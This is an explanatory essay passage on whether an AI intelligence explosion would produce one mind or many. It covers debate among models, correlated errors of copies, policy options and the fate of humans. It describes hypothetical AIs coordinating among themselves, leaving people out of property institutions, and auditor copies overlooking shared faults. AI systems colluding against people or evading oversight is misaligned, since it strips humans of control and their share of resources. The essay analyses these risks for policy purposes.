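The experiment may even favour one mind over many. If a single model can get some of the benefits of debate by arguing with itself, it has less need of other minds. The voices also lack much of what makes a real group useful, because they share the same training and none of them can independently find out something the others don't know.

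Separate models may still have an advantage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model reflecting alone can become increasingly confident in a wrong answer, while a second model may prompt it to consider a different one. It also reports that using different underlying models was critical to the performance of ChatEval, a team of AI referees that debate the quality of a text. A direct test would compare how many new problems one model and a team of different models solve with the same amount of computing. Kim and colleagues did not run that comparison.

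### Many copies of one design

A company can train one model and run a million copies of it. Engineers would have designed the model, and its copies could do different work, hold different information and talk to one another, so the population would be both designed and plural. The prediction that there will be many AIs is therefore not an argument against a designed intelligence explosion.

How much the copies gain from their numbers depends on the task. If a proof has 1,000 separate steps, 1,000 identical copies can work on one each. If they are all estimating the same quantity, their shared mistakes limit them. When the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

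*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. Even at 0.1 it is only about 10, and adding a million more copies would hardly change it.

Conversation between AI agents doesn't necessarily keep their ideas diverse. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents developed shared conventions and biases without central control. It also cites work linking heavy communication to agents settling too early on the same scientific ideas.

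Whether a million copies are one mind or many also depends on their goals. Two copies arguing opposite sides of a lawsuit are opponents, at least during the case. Copies that all work towards the same goal could act together much better than people do. Yudkowsky compares such cases to an insect colony, whose members share a genetic interest, and doubts that a large mind must break up into conflicting parts. If he is right, the huge population that Evans and colleagues expect could also be the single winner that Yudkowsky fears.

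### What each answer would mean for policy

If one project is likely to win, its safety matters far more than that of the others. Yudkowsky suggests that governments or donors could then try to give a well-intentioned project a big enough lead. If progress depended mainly on algorithms, the project would mainly need the best researchers; if progress depended on hardware, it would mainly need the most computing power. He doesn't think being slightly safer than the runner-up would be enough, just as getting nine-tenths of a phone number right doesn't connect you to someone who is nine-tenths the right person.

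Hanson warned that most people who took a plan to build an all-powerful AI seriously would see the plan as an act of war, no matter how kind its makers promised the AI would be. Backing one project could also start the race that this policy is meant to prevent.

If many projects are likely to advance together, rules and institutions matter more. Hanson compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who should be allowed to keep the dogs only if they can pay for any harm the dogs cause. Insurers would then have a reason to test AI systems and slow down risky ones. Developers who feared being left behind could buy shares in one another.

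Evans and colleagues propose governing AI agents with something like a constitution. Courts work because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are clear whoever fills them, and the researchers want AI agents to have similarly clear roles. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the government's systems. The researchers also worry that fear of a single all-powerful mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

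Their plan would work best if the checking systems were independent. An auditor that is a copy of the system it audits may overlook the same faults, so a government might need to buy its auditor from a different company. A rule for the few companies able to train the most powerful models would be useful whether an intelligence explosion produced one mind or many, since most of the agents in a world of many minds could be copies of those companies' models.

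### People in a world of many AIs

A global intelligence explosion could leave humans behind. Yudkowsky points out that AIs could exchange better ways of thinking, but people could not install them, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and the brain has no way to load new software. He compares people to a country like North Korea, which can stay poor while the rest of the world grows because its laws keep out foreign investment. Someone could secretly start a business there, but only a person who cared about North Koreans would choose to. Most AIs would likewise do better by investing in one another than in people, unless they cared about people for their own sake.

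People can benefit from discoveries they could never have made, as patients do when they take a medicine, but they could still lose most of their share of economic output. Suppose people and machines each produce half of everything today, human output stays constant, and machine output doubles every year. After ten years, people would produce about 0.1% of the total. They could still be rich if they owned many of the machines and the machines respected their property.

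Hanson argued in 2008 that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking people would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that they won't race ahead of humans together. If they did race ahead together, and had no particular concern for people, they could agree to leave us out of those institutions. He later added that AIs might be able to trust each other by inspecting each other's code, which they could not do with humans.

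Human history offers some support for both views. Rich countries often respect the property of poorer ones, but settlers with strong property laws of their own have also taken land from people those laws did not protect. Evans and colleagues say that people will remain "in the loop", but they give no reason why AIs would keep people there once people slowed them down. Yudkowsky sees one advantage in the global outcome, which is that people would benefit even if only some of the AIs cared about them. If one AI in a million did, and every AI controlled an equal share of the universe's resources, people would still benefit from an immense amount of matter and energy, though someone would first have to work out how to build an AI that cared about people.
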